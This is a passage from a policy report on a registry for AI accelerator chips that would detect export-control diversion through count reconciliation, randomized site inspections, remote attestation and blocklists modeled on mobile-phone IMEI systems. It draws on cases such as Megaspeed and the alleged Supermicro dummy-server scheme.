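Balancing the storeroom and the servers separately helps to locate the missing 48 packages. The storeroom began with 160 spares and used 64 to replace faulty modules, so it should have 96, and it does. The servers should still hold 8,000 packages, because every faulty module was replaced, but they hold 7,952, so the whole gap is in the servers. The site would report 7,952 if six complete servers, with eight packages each, were missing.

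If a site with 1,000 eight-package servers is 48 packages short, the custodian shouldn't assume that six whole servers are missing, because 48 empty slots would produce the same total. Each package's entry names the server that holds it, so the custodian can list the missing packages and see whether they belong to six servers or to 48. Six whole servers could be missing for several innocent reasons. The company may have moved them to another building and reported it late, or returned them complete to the server maker, whose repair log is separate from Nvidia's. Packages taken from 48 different servers would be harder to explain.

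The source of each figure matters as much as the sum. The count of returned modules should come from Nvidia, not from the cloud company, because the company could report diverted modules as returned for repair. If the company claims 112 returns and Nvidia's log has 64 serial numbers, the difference is again 48.

### When the totals match and the identities don't

Now suppose the servers report all 8,000 packages. The balance is zero, so a custodian who compares only totals would close the case, but comparing the two lists of identities would reveal a discrepancy.

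| | Shipped to the company | Found at the site or returned |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 8,112 | 8,112 |
| On this list only | 48 | 48 |
| Total | 8,160 | 8,160 |

Forty-eight packages that Nvidia shipped to this company are missing, and 48 that it never shipped to the company are there instead. The totals match, but 96 entries are wrong. A reconciliation should therefore always report the two unmatched groups separately instead of subtracting one from the other.

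A warehouse mistake could cause this mismatch. If a distributor swapped six of the cloud company's servers with six meant for another customer, both would have the right number of machines but the wrong identities. The custodian could confirm the swap in minutes, because the other customer's list would show the same mismatch in reverse.

The worse explanation is that the cloud company sold 48 new packages and replaced them with second-hand ones. The registry may still show where the replacements came from, since their last recorded owner should have reported reselling them. If that owner says the chips are still in its racks, its site needs a check too.

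The warranty log can reveal a similar substitution. An owner could buy 48 dead modules, return them for repair and sell 48 working ones. The number of returns would look right, but the returned modules would not belong to the consignment. Nvidia would have to record the package's identity as well as the module's serial number, because identifiers can be altered.

If someone has copied the identities of the sold chips, the totals and the lists will match, and only a visit can expose the substitution.

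### Chips that nobody enrolled

All the comparisons so far begin with the list of chips Nvidia enrolled. A package that left the factory without an entry would not appear in Nvidia's shipments, the registry or the cloud company's reports, so the three would still match. To find it, the custodian has to start at the factory.

Suppose TSMC processed 400 wafers for the consignment's chips, each with room for about 60 large dies, or 24,000 in all. Tests passed 70 per cent of them, leaving 16,800 good dies. Each package takes two dies, so the packaging line could start 8,400 packages. The line reported 232 failures, leaving 8,168 good packages. Nvidia enrolled 8,160 in the registry, so eight packages, enough to fill a server, have no entry.

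The custodian could not detect this from wafer counts alone. An uncertainty of one percentage point in the share of good dies would leave the count uncertain by 240 dies, or 120 packages. The custodian needs the number of dies that passed, which the factory already has from its tests.

Scrap is the remaining weak point. If the packaging company had reported 240 failures instead of 232, the balance would have closed exactly. Scrap figures therefore need evidence, such as an identity for every failed package and a certificate of destruction for a sample that an auditor picks. A company that wanted to hide a large number of good packages would also have to report an unusually high failure rate month after month, while neighboring packaging lines reported normal rates.

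A die may spend weeks or months in packaging and testing, so the custodian should compare the dies finished in one quarter with the packages enrolled over the following two. Until those two quarters end, it should treat any unmatched dies as work in progress.

### The TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators

In 2024 the analysis company TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, Huawei's AI accelerator, and found a compute die that TSMC had made. US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC matched the die to a design it had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip company. It then stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Officials later told the think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies.

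TSMC could name the customer quickly because each chip design belongs to a single customer, but the design of a smuggled B200 would lead investigators only to Nvidia. To trace the chip to its buyer, they would need the ID in the die's fuses and the packaging and sales records that link that ID to a server.

The case also shows that sales records can match even when the goods are diverted. TSMC's record of dies sold presumably agreed with its customer's orders, but there was no matching number of finished Sophgo products, and nobody was required to look for them. If a registry had tracked advanced dies through to packaging, two million dies with no packages would have stood out within months. A designer could have claimed that the dies were for products outside the registry's scope, but an auditor could then have asked to see some of those products.

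BIS explained in its January 2025 foundry rule that when a factory doesn't control the final packaging, someone can later assemble its dies into products above the control limits. The rule accepts transistor counts from vetted packaging companies to guard against false descriptions of a chip. Those counts don't show how many dies a company received or how many packages it produced, so a registry would need the company to report both.

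### Megaspeed's conflicting counts

Megaspeed is the best-documented recent case in which trade data, sales records and site counts disagreed. The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) say that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police that June.

According to Grunewald, the gap was in the site count, because Nvidia's audit in late 2025 at first failed to find about 50,000 of the 136,000 or more chips that Megaspeed had reportedly imported. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, places the gap in the sales count instead, citing Bloomberg that Nvidia told US officials 50,000 fewer chips had been sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners than was the case.

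The two gaps are the same size and may well consist of the same chips. If Nvidia's list left out 50,000 chips that server makers had sold, an auditor could have found every chip on the list and still been 50,000 short of the import total. That would fit Nvidia's statement in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be. It would also mean that the first problem was an incomplete sales record, whatever happened to the chips afterwards.

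Two other discrepancies are unresolved. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia also says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. Yet Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that November. The Commerce Department has allowed Nvidia to send replacement parts since the ban, but 17,544 is about an eighth of all the chips Megaspeed had reportedly imported, far more than ordinary repairs would need. The chips may have come from a server maker or reseller that had bought them earlier.

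Site counts also go out of date. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reported in April that the landlord of Megaspeed's largest site had dropped it as a tenant. The servers Nvidia had seen there the previous autumn would have had to move. Nvidia would not comment on whether it knew of the change.

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public charges or court filings as of 1 December. The conflicting counts don't prove diversion, but they show how long a gap of tens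 of thousands of chips can go unresolved when different parties hold the import total, the sales list and the site count, and nobody has to reconcile them by chip identity.

With a registry, each server maker would have recorded its transfers to Megaspeed by chip identity, so the 50,000 chips would have been listed either under Megaspeed's account or still under a server maker's. The listed holder would then have had to say where they were.

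### What each comparison can find

Officials first noticed that Megaspeed's imports were too large for the data centres it had declared, according to Tom's Hardware. Grunewald makes the same comparison for a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred.

This test needs no serial numbers, but it detects only very large gaps. A B200 server draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so the consignment needs up to about 14 megawatts before cooling. The six missing servers would account for about 84 kilowatts, or 0.6 per cent, which ordinary changes in workload would hide. Ansari adds that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that nobody has published error rates for the method.

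| Comparison | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Good dies against packages | Dies that went to an undeclared product | Good dies reported as scrap |
| Good packages against enrolments | Packages sold without an entry | Good packages reported as scrap |
| Vendor's sales against server makers' purchases and sales | Chips that left the recorded chain early | Resales by the first operator |
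| Sales against import declarations | Buyers who import more than sellers report | Goods under vague codes or false names |
| One country's exports against another's imports | Routes with large undeclared flows | Which chips and which company |
| Purchases against the site's list of identities | Chips sold after delivery, and substitutes | Copied identities, and moves after the count |
| Claimed returns against the warranty log | Sales disguised as repairs | Repairs by independent workshops |
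| Imports against data-centre power | Large fleets with nowhere to run | A few missing servers |

Comparing two countries' trade figures revealed the sixfold gap between Malaysia's and China's records of server trade. Officials in the transit country can improve such comparisons. Fortune (2025) reported on US pressure on Malaysia to monitor Nvidia shipments, and since July 2025 Malaysia has required companies to give 30 days' notice before sending American AI chips out of the country. Smugglers won't give notice, but shipping the chips without it is now an offence in Malaysia as well.

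Investigators can also use the records to trace a chip that turns up in the wrong place. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Bloomberg traced one GB300 rack in a Chinese data centre to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte. With a registry, investigators could then look up every owner after Gigabyte.

No single organisation would hold all of these records. Vendors and factories would send chip identities and totals to the custodian. BIS would compare export filings and licences itself, because the law keeps them confidential, and return only the mismatches. Foreign customs data are harder to get officially, although journalists and researchers evidently obtain some. Once a quarter, BIS could at least check each large buyer's imports against the chips registered to that buyer.

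### How large an honest gap can be

Nuclear inspectors calculate a similar balance for each plant and call the result "material unaccounted for". They expect it to differ slightly from zero, because nobody can measure plutonium in a tank exactly. Accelerators can be counted exactly, so their final balance should be zero, although the first calculation will seldom give that result because some paperwork is always late or wrong.

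Mistaken entries and modules in transit would normally leave about 17 packages unmatched in the first comparison. If one entry in 1,000 contains a mistake, the consignment has about eight wrong entries. If 160 modules fail each year and a faulty one spends three weeks between the owner's report and the manufacturer's, about nine are in transit at any time. If the causes are independent, the total will vary by about four either way (the square root of 17) and should exceed 30 in well under one comparison in 100. A gap of 48 is therefore too large to leave to routine correspondence.

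These rates are guesses, and the custodian should replace them with measured ones after the first year. The limit also shouldn't be a fixed percentage, because random errors partly cancel out in a larger fleet. Thirty packages are 0.37 per cent of the consignment, but the same calculation for an owner of 136,000 chips gives a limit of about 340, or 0.25 per cent. Megaspeed's gap of 50,000 was 37 per cent, far above either limit.

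A limit on the size of the gap between the registry and other records can't be the only rule, since an owner who knew the limit could sell 20 chips and stay below it. Honest mismatches clear as parcels arrive and clerks correct their errors, so most of the packages on the unmatched list change from month to month, but chips that somebody has sold stay on it. A sensible rule would require an immediate inspection when the gap exceeds the limit, and would mark any package as missing if it was still unmatched after 30 days, even if it was the only one.

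## Checking machines on site against the registry

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert Supermicro's AI servers to China. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Steven Chang, who managed its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a contractor. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of Supermicro's servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. A logistics company allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

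To hide this, the men and their partners allegedly set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of the real machines, where the customer was supposed to be storing its purchases. Supermicro's audit in August 2025 covered a warehouse stocked with them. Some of the dummies were used again for a Commerce Department check, which Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and a broker preparing for that check. They used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes.

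Nonpro Archive's summary of the indictment also describes a "friendly" auditor, managed access during audits, and false leases that made the customer appear to have enough data-centre space. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* adds that, according to prosecutors, one auditor was enjoying himself elsewhere at the customer's expense when he should have been inspecting a site.

*Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 and will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, so the case against them still rests on allegations. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and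 says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

### The reading that would have exposed the dummies

The work with the hair dryer makes sense only if the men expected inspectors to count boxes and compare stickers with a list. A replica with the right sticker passes both tests. The indictment covers servers with Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). All three chips have a device key. If an inspector had switched on a dummy and asked a GPU inside it to sign a random number, no signature would have come back. Genuine servers sometimes fail to start too, but three or four failures in a row would have been hard to explain.

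A warehouse may not have a suitable power supply for switching on a boxed server, so the inspector may have to take the selected machines to a test bench or a nearby data centre. This problem could be common. Crypto News Navigator reports that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs in Megaspeed's data centres and also had to inspect separate warehouses.

### An inspection, step by step

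For the made-up consignment, with 8,000 installed chips and 160 spares, a visit could go as follows:

1. The custodian freezes the registry's lists for all the cloud company's sites at the same moment, so that the company can't explain a gap afterwards by reporting a move or a repair.
2. Once the inspector is inside the building, the custodian's software picks servers at random from the list for that site. The company has to show the inspector where each one is.
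3. The inspector unplugs a selected server's network cables and restarts it from a drive that the inspector brought. The server then can't forward the question to a GPU somewhere else.
4. The inspector sends each of the eight GPUs a fresh random number and collects the signed answers.
5. The custodian checks the answers against the registry. A genuine GPU that belongs in a different server counts as a discrepancy.
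6. The inspector opens a few of the selected servers, counts the modules and looks for signs of tampering, since a copied key would also give a valid answer.
7. The inspector then walks through the halls and storerooms, picks machines that the software did not select, and looks them up in the registry.

The walk in step 7 finds machines missing from the list, which a sample drawn from the list cannot do. An unlisted server may be an old one that nobody enrolled, a smuggled one, or a substitute for one the company sold.

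The signed answers also protect against false reports by an auditor who is friendly with the operator. An auditor can report seeing 500 servers without visiting the site, but can't produce 232 valid signatures without access to the chips. The auditor could still get the signatures from chips at another site, so two people from different organizations should make each visit.

### How many chips to check

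Checking every chip by hand would take weeks, so the inspector checks a sample. Suppose a site should have *N* chips, *m* of them are missing, and the inspector picks *n* at random from the list. The chance that the sample contains none of the missing chips is:

P = C(*N* − *m*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*) ≈ (1 − *m*/*N*)^*n*

Suppose an inspector picks chips at random from the registry, without repeats, and wants at least a 95 per cent chance of picking one that is missing. If 400 of the 8,000 chips listed as installed are missing, the chance that all n chips picked are present is about 0.95^n. This is about 0.051 for 58 chips and 0.048 for 59, so the inspector needs to pick 59. If only 80 are missing, the inspector needs to pick 293.

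The sample size needed to detect missing chips depends mostly on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. In Nvidia's first audit of Megaspeed, 50,000 of 136,000 chips were unaccounted for. A random sample of seven from a complete list of identities would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

Chips usually go missing in groups, however, and inspectors visit servers, not single chips. A sample of 293 chips picked separately would be spread over about 258 of the 1,000 servers. It would be tempting to read 37 whole servers instead, because that gives 296 chips for a seventh of the walking. But if the 80 missing chips were in ten whole servers, 37 servers would have less than a one-in-three chance of including any of them. The right sample depends on how the owner removed the chips:

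| Missing chips | Servers affected | Servers to check for a 95% chance | Chips read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, as whole servers | 50 | 57 | 456 |
| 80, as whole servers | 10 | 258 | 2,064 |
| 200, two from each server | 100 | 29 | 232 |
| 80, one from each server | 80 | 36 | 288 |

An owner who wants to cheat would therefore do best to sell a few complete servers and leave dummies in their places, since a simple count would reveal empty places. Repeated visits are the cheapest way to catch this. If an inspector checks 29 servers each quarter, a single visit has only about a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten dummies. The chance rises to 69 per cent after a year and 97 per cent after three years if the inspector draws a new sample each time.

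Repeat visits also help detect chips removed after a check. According to Tom's Hardware, US authorities have uncovered smuggling schemes in which companies removed accelerators from servers after an inspection. A site that passed last week should have the same chance of a visit next week as any other site.

The spares need their own sample. If 16 of the 160 spares were dead modules swapped in for working ones, the inspector would have to test 27 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. That takes four loads of an eight-module test server.

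### Notice, moved servers and broken chips

An inspector needs to give a data centre some notice, if only to get through its security, but the owner shouldn't learn which servers will be checked until the inspector is in the hall. The owner could then have an hour to move customers' work off a selected machine while the inspector stays beside it. If each check takes half an hour, checking 29 eight-GPU servers uses 116 GPU-hours, worth about $350 at $3 per GPU-hour.

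Visits abroad often take much longer to arrange. Under a policy from October 2022, BIS gives a foreign government 60 days to allow a check before starting to restrict the company. That is enough time to build dummies and move stickers. The delay helps an owner much less if the check covers device keys, because the owner would have to get the original chips back.

Advance notice also lets an owner show the same machines twice. Suppose a cloud company keeps 500 servers at each of two sites and has secretly sold 100 from the second. After the inspector leaves the first site, the company drives 100 servers to the second overnight. An inspector who only counts machines would find 500 at each site, and one who reads labels would be fooled if the company had put the sold servers' stickers on the borrowed ones. But the signatures from the borrowed servers' GPUs would still identify them as chips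 from the first site. Checking 14 of the servers listed at the second site, chosen at random, would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one borrowed server. The same test would expose servers borrowed from another company.

For older chips without such keys, inspectors would have to visit all of an owner's sites on the same day or put numbered seals on the servers they have seen.

Some of the selected chips will be broken. The inspector shouldn't accept a replacement that the owner suggests, because an owner could then call every missing chip faulty. The custodian should record the chip as unconfirmed, and the inspector should seal the module and send it to the manufacturer, which can check whether it is the selected chip. If about ten of the 8,000 installed modules are dead at any time, a sample of 232 would contain three or more dead modules only about once in 300 visits, so an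 inspector who finds three should draw a larger sample.

### Who inspects

Sellers have done much of the checking so far. Fortune cites a report that Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell in late 2024 to verify that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. These checks depend on the sellers' staff being honest, and prosecutors in Taiwan allege that some were not. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports that staff from Nvidia and Supermicro must inspect the site for any order of more than eight servers. Prosecutors say the defendants, who include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two at Supermicro's, got an order for 130 servers approved by claiming that the site had been inspected. The defendants allegedly knew that the data centre didn't have enough electricity for that many servers.

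Of the 130 servers, 74 went to Chinese buyers and the authorities seized the other 56. At about 14 kilowatts each, the servers would have needed roughly 1.8 megawatts, so an independent inspector could have caught the problem by comparing that figure with the site's power contract. The inspector's pay should not depend on the sale.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no stake in sales, but it has few staff. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that export control officers carry out post-shipment verifications, which are visits to check that goods are where they should be, on less than 1 per cent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year (Commerce OIG, 2026). GAO, the US government's audit office, counted 585 funded positions in the bureau in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013, and criticized it for lacking a long-term workforce plan. In its *BIS FY2026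 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the bureau asked for $239 million for its defence-related work, about twice the 2024 amount. The Next Web reports that BIS received a 23 per cent increase for 2026.

If 500 sites abroad hold registered chips, and each visit takes two inspectors five working days, including travel and the report, then visiting every site once a year would take roughly 23 inspectors. Quarterly visits would take about 90. That is a lot for a bureau of BIS's size, which also has to check machine tools, aircraft parts and everything else it controls. The November 2026 rule will add to its workload.

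Paying for inspections is less of a problem. If an inspector abroad costs $250,000 a year and each trip costs $3,000 a person, a visit to the consignment's site would cost about $17,000, or $2 a chip. BIS could pay for this from the fee at first sale. It could hire accredited private inspectors for most visits and have its own officers repeat a random few.

### Site visits and remote attestation

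Remote attestation is far cheaper than a visit, but weaker in some respects:

| | Remote attestation | Site visit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for the consignment | Almost nothing after set-up | About $17,000 |
| Installed chips covered | All 8,000, every week | 232 in a sample of 29 servers |
| Ten dummy servers | Finds them at once, unless someone forwards the questions | Finds them in about one visit in four |
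| Questions forwarded to a chip elsewhere | Usually misses this | Finds it in the servers it samples |
| Boxed spares | Misses them | Finds fakes by testing a sample |
| Unlisted machines | Misses them | Finds them if they are at the site |
| Copied device keys | May notice one key at two sites | Finds them only by opening the server |
| Chips sold between checks | Notices within about a week | Notices at the next visit, if at all |

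Remote checks and site visits work best together. Weekly remote checks would have exposed thousands of unresponsive dummies without a site visit, so a cheat would need to keep every sold chip connected and responding, or extract its key. Site visits would then only need to test whether the responses come from the right machines. A small sample can be enough to detect widespread cheating, and small-scale cheating gains little for the effort.

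BIS should choose perhaps half of its site visits at random and make the rest wherever remote checks or the paper balance show a gap. If every visit followed a warning, an owner who could fake the remote answers would never see an inspector. Neither kind of visit can find an undeclared data centre, so inspectors would still depend on customs data and tips to learn that it exists.

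## Blocking a listed chip, with mobile phones as the precedent

Knowing that a chip is missing doesn't stop its new holder from using it. Mobile operators have the same problem with stolen phones, and since the early 2000s many have refused to connect any phone whose identification number is on a shared blocklist.

### How a network recognizes a phone

Every phone with a cellular modem has a 15-digit International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI). The first eight digits are a type code for the model, the next six identify one unit, and the last is a check digit. In 490154203237518, the type code is 49015420, the unit number is 323751 and the check digit is 8. Six digits allow a million units per type code, so a popular model needs several codes.

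The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, issues the type codes to brand owners and manufacturers, according to its *SG.18 Device Registry Specification and Access Policy* (2026). Manufacturers then number their own phones.

The check digit follows from the other 14:

1. Take every second digit, starting with the second, which gives 9, 1, 4, 0, 2, 7 and 1. Doubling them gives 18, 2, 8, 0, 4, 14 and 2.
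2. Add the two digits of any result above 9, so that 18 becomes 9 and 14 becomes 5. The seven results now add up to 30.
3. Add the digits that were not doubled: 4 + 0 + 5 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 22. The total is 52.
4. The check digit brings the total up to the next multiple of ten, so it is 60 − 52 = 8.

The check digit catches any single wrong digit and almost every swap of two neighbouring digits. A chip registry could use one for module labels. The clerk who typed M-5083 instead of M-5038 would then also have entered the label's check digit, 5, and the form would have rejected the entry because the check digit for 5083 is 1. A check digit does not stop forgers, who can calculate the correct one themselves.

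When a phone joins a network, the network requests its IMEI and looks it up in a database called an equipment identity register. If the number is on the blocklist, the network refuses service, even if a thief has replaced the SIM card. But the reported number does not prove the phone's identity, because IMEIs, like module serial numbers, can be altered.

### The shared list

Mobile operators first kept separate lists of blocked phones, so a phone blocked on one network would still work on another. GSMA's *IMEI Database Overview* (2014) describes the central database created to solve this. Each operator's register connected to it every day to share its latest entries. The database is now called the Device Registry, and its rules address several problems that a chip blocklist would also have.

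Operators, manufacturers, insurers, resellers and inventory managers can add phones to the list, but only operators that can block phones may download it. Each entry includes a reason, such as stolen or lost, faulty, obtained by fraud, or blocked by a court. Only the organization that listed a phone can remove it, and it must normally give a matching reason, such as "found" for a phone listed as stolen. If two organizations have listed the same number, the registry counts both entries, so a network can wait until both are removed before restoring service.

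The rule on fraud is the most relevant to export controls. An operator needs enough evidence for a police complaint before it lists a phone as fraudulently obtained. Even then, the GSMA doesn't expect operators in other countries to act on the entry, because countries define fraud differently. Countries disagree much more about whether selling a B200 to a Chinese company is wrong.

The list can handle large numbers of devices. One record can cover 500 consecutive IMEIs, so 17 records would be enough for all 8,160 accelerators in the made-up consignment if their numbers were consecutive. Getting operators to use the list has been harder. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, found that operators made little use of it, mostly because of its cost (ITU (2018)). Mobile News' *Fighting Back* reports that more than 130 operators exchange data. The Metropolitan Police's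 technology chief, Darren Scates, told British MPs that this was about 10 per cent of the world's operators, with poor coverage in Africa, the Middle East and the Far East (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence* (2025)).

Operators that do take part can choose which entries to download. GSMA's *Terms of Use and Disclaimer* therefore warns people who look up a second-hand phone that a clear result doesn't guarantee it will work on every network.

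### Blocking listed phones or admitting only registered ones

Some countries go further and refuse any phone that isn't registered.

| Country | Start | Phones that networks refuse | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2002 | Reported lost or stolen | Up to five years in prison for altering an IMEI |
| Colombia | 2011 | Reported stolen, and unregistered ones under the original rules | Six to eight years in prison for altering a phone's identity |
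| Turkey | 2006 | Unregistered | About 45,600 lira (more than $1,000) to register a phone from abroad in 2025 |
| Pakistan | 2018 | Unregistered or duplicated | About 27 million duplicated IMEIs blocked by 2025, and under a million lost or stolen phones |
| India | 2019 in Mumbai, 2023 nationwide | Reported lost or stolen | About 3.7 million phones blocked and 700,000 recovered by late 2025 |

Registration catches phones that a blocklist misses. If a thief gives a stolen phone an invented number, that number won't be on the blocklist, but it won't be on the register either. A thief can still copy the number of a registered phone, which is why Pakistan has found so many duplicates.

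Turkey and Pakistan register phones largely to collect import taxes. Pakistan's legal phone imports rose from about 17 million in 2018 to about 28 million in 2019, the first full year of blocking. Other things changed too, but a rise that large suggests that many buyers switched from smuggled phones to taxed ones. This is probably the most encouraging result for a chip registry, since it concerns smuggling. But blocking depended on the networks in the country where the phones ended up, and the Chinese authorities have much less reason to keep out smuggled accelerators than Pakistan had to keep out smuggled phones.

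Duplicated numbers also make it easy to block the wrong people. In 2020, police in the Indian city of Meerut found more than 13,000 phones using one IMEI. Blocking that number to disable one stolen phone would have cut off all the others. Turkey dealt with this problem by pairing a duplicated number with its legitimate user's phone line, so that it works only with that line. The GSMA marks such numbers in its registry as known or suspected duplicates and lets each operator decide what to do.

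### Did blocking reduce theft?

Good evidence that blocklists reduce theft is hard to find. UK operators had shared a list for 11 years when Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013, which stops anyone from setting up a wiped iPhone without the previous owner's password, wherever the phone is. Over the next year, iPhone thefts fell by about 40 per cent in San Francisco and 25 per cent in New York, and smartphone thefts in London fell by about half, according to figures that officials from the three cities published in 2015. The officials had campaigned for such locks, and there was no comparison group, but simultaneous falls in three cities are reasonable evidence that the lock deterred thefts that the list had not.

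The effect didn't last in London. Police recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies there in 2024. Apple told the MPs that 91 per cent of its UK users had Activation Lock switched on, yet about 80 per cent of the phones reported to the Metropolitan Police as stolen were iPhones. A stolen phone sold for £300 to £400 on the street, compared with £1,000 to £1,300 new.

The police had given Apple and Google the IMEIs of about 4,000 stolen phones and asked where the phones had reconnected. About three-quarters had gone abroad, 28 per cent of them to Algeria and another 28 per cent to China or Hong Kong. Commander James Conway estimated that about three-quarters of the exported phones were in use again. Scates thought UK blocking was "not too bad" and was probably why most stolen phones now left the country.

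### The disputes in Britain and India

In October 2023 the Metropolitan Police asked Apple and Google to refuse their online services to any phone whose IMEI was listed as stolen. Both companies operate worldwide, so their refusal would also apply in countries whose networks ignore the list. By the June 2025 hearing neither had agreed. Apple's Gary Davis said that criminals might have phones blocked out of malice or for blackmail, and that every month more than 1,000 people tried to impersonate customers to get their data or delete their accounts. The police answered that Vodafone saw no significant abuse of network blocking, and that a company could always reverse a mistake. Google's Simon Wingrove said that carriers had built the list for their own use, and that the industry would first have to decide whether other companies could safely act on it.

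The police and Apple also disagreed about who had the data. The police said they shared every stolen IMEI they received with the phone networks, while Davis said Apple received few requests about stolen devices. A custodian should therefore send its list directly to each company that is meant to act on it, and check that the company received it.

Later that year the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the Home Secretary, accusing the companies of failing to adopt measures that would make stolen phones less valuable, according to the BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*. In June 2026 the police announced that Apple had agreed to exchange identifiers of stolen phones with them and had changed its security worldwide. TechRadar's *This is going to make a massive difference* describes a delay that gives owners time to mark a phone as stolen before a thief can take it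 over. The police commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said that thieves had failed to reset the "vast majority" of phones stolen in recent weeks.

Thefts have since fallen further. *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (Metropolitan Police, 2026) reports 39,793 offences from January to August 2026, 19 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Apple's change probably explains only part of the fall. Offences had already fallen by 12 per cent in 2025, and police arrested more than 700 people in September 2026 alone. Offences fell by almost 50 per cent in Westminster, where policing was heaviest, and a worldwide change to iPhones can't explain why they fell so much more there than in other boroughs. Criminals have also adapted by posing as trusted organizations to trick owners into revealing their passwords.

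The Metropolitan Police still want a law. Their *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* asks for minimum technical standards and for phone companies to publish how many stolen phones reconnect. Without an equivalent figure for chips, nobody could tell whether a chip registry's blocklist was working.

On 28 November 2025 India's telecoms department ordered manufacturers to install Sanchar Saathi, a government app for reporting lost phones and checking IMEIs, on all new phones within 90 days and to ensure that users could not disable it. Opposition politicians and privacy groups called the app a surveillance tool, and Apple reportedly planned to refuse. The government withdrew the order on 3 December but kept its phone blocklist, which had attracted far less criticism. Accelerator owners may likewise object less to a list that outsiders consult than to compulsory software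 on their servers.

### Who could refuse a listed accelerator

A phone without a network is of little use to most buyers. A Wi-Fi-only tablet has no IMEI, as GSMA explains to people checking second-hand devices, so it can't be blocklisted. An accelerator is more like that tablet, because it can train a model in a building with no outside connection, though its owner may still want services from other companies.

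US law already gives some of these companies a reason to refuse. Export rules forbid anyone to sell, finance, store, transport or service a controlled item while knowing that someone has exported it illegally. A company can now plausibly say it didn't know, but that excuse would be much weaker if it could check a list, although a chip listed as missing may not have been exported illegally.

Suppose the cloud company has secretly sold 360 B200s worth $30,000 each, and the custodian has listed them all. The rough costs below use the report's earlier assumptions of a 2 per cent yearly failure rate and a rent of $3 an hour.

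| Service refused | Cost to the chips' new holder | Way round it | Harm to an owner listed by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver and firmware downloads | Close to nothing | Copy the files from another machine | Missing security fixes |
| Manufacturer's repairs | $14,000 to $210,000 a year | Independent workshops | Up to $30,000 for a dead module |
| Cloud marketplaces | Up to $9.5 million a year in lost rent | Rent to customers directly, or use the chips | $72 a day for each chip |
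| Resale platforms | A lower price, or a slower sale | Private buyers who don't care | A delayed sale |
| Insurance and loans | Uninsured losses, and no borrowing against the chips | Pay cash and accept the risk | A possible breach of loan terms |

Every Nvidia GPU needs a driver, but refusing downloads would be easy to get around because one driver file works on any number of machines. A single unlisted customer could supply a whole smuggling network. The download site would also have to require a signed response from each GPU, which would inconvenience every honest user. Even if the site refused every listed chip, drivers already downloaded would keep working.

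Chips are repaired individually, so the manufacturer can check each one when it arrives. About seven of the 360 chips would fail each year. Replacing all seven would cost $210,000, but repairing them elsewhere would cost about $14,000, at about $2,000 each. By 2025, about a dozen workshops in Shenzhen were repairing restricted Nvidia chips, and one handled up to 500 a month. The manufacturer might do better to accept a listed module, keep it and report the sender to the custodian, since a refusal warns the holder and returns the evidence.

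Cloud marketplaces, where owners rent out GPUs to strangers, could cause smugglers the largest losses. They can require a signed response from a GPU before offering it to customers, so they don't have to trust a number the device reports, as a mobile network does. They could also copy Turkey and admit only chips in the registry, which would exclude unlisted smuggled chips. That would be unfair to owners of older accelerators until they had a chance to register. These measures would hurt only smugglers who rent chips out. If the 360 chips went to a company that trains its own models, it would be unaffected by a marketplace's refusal.

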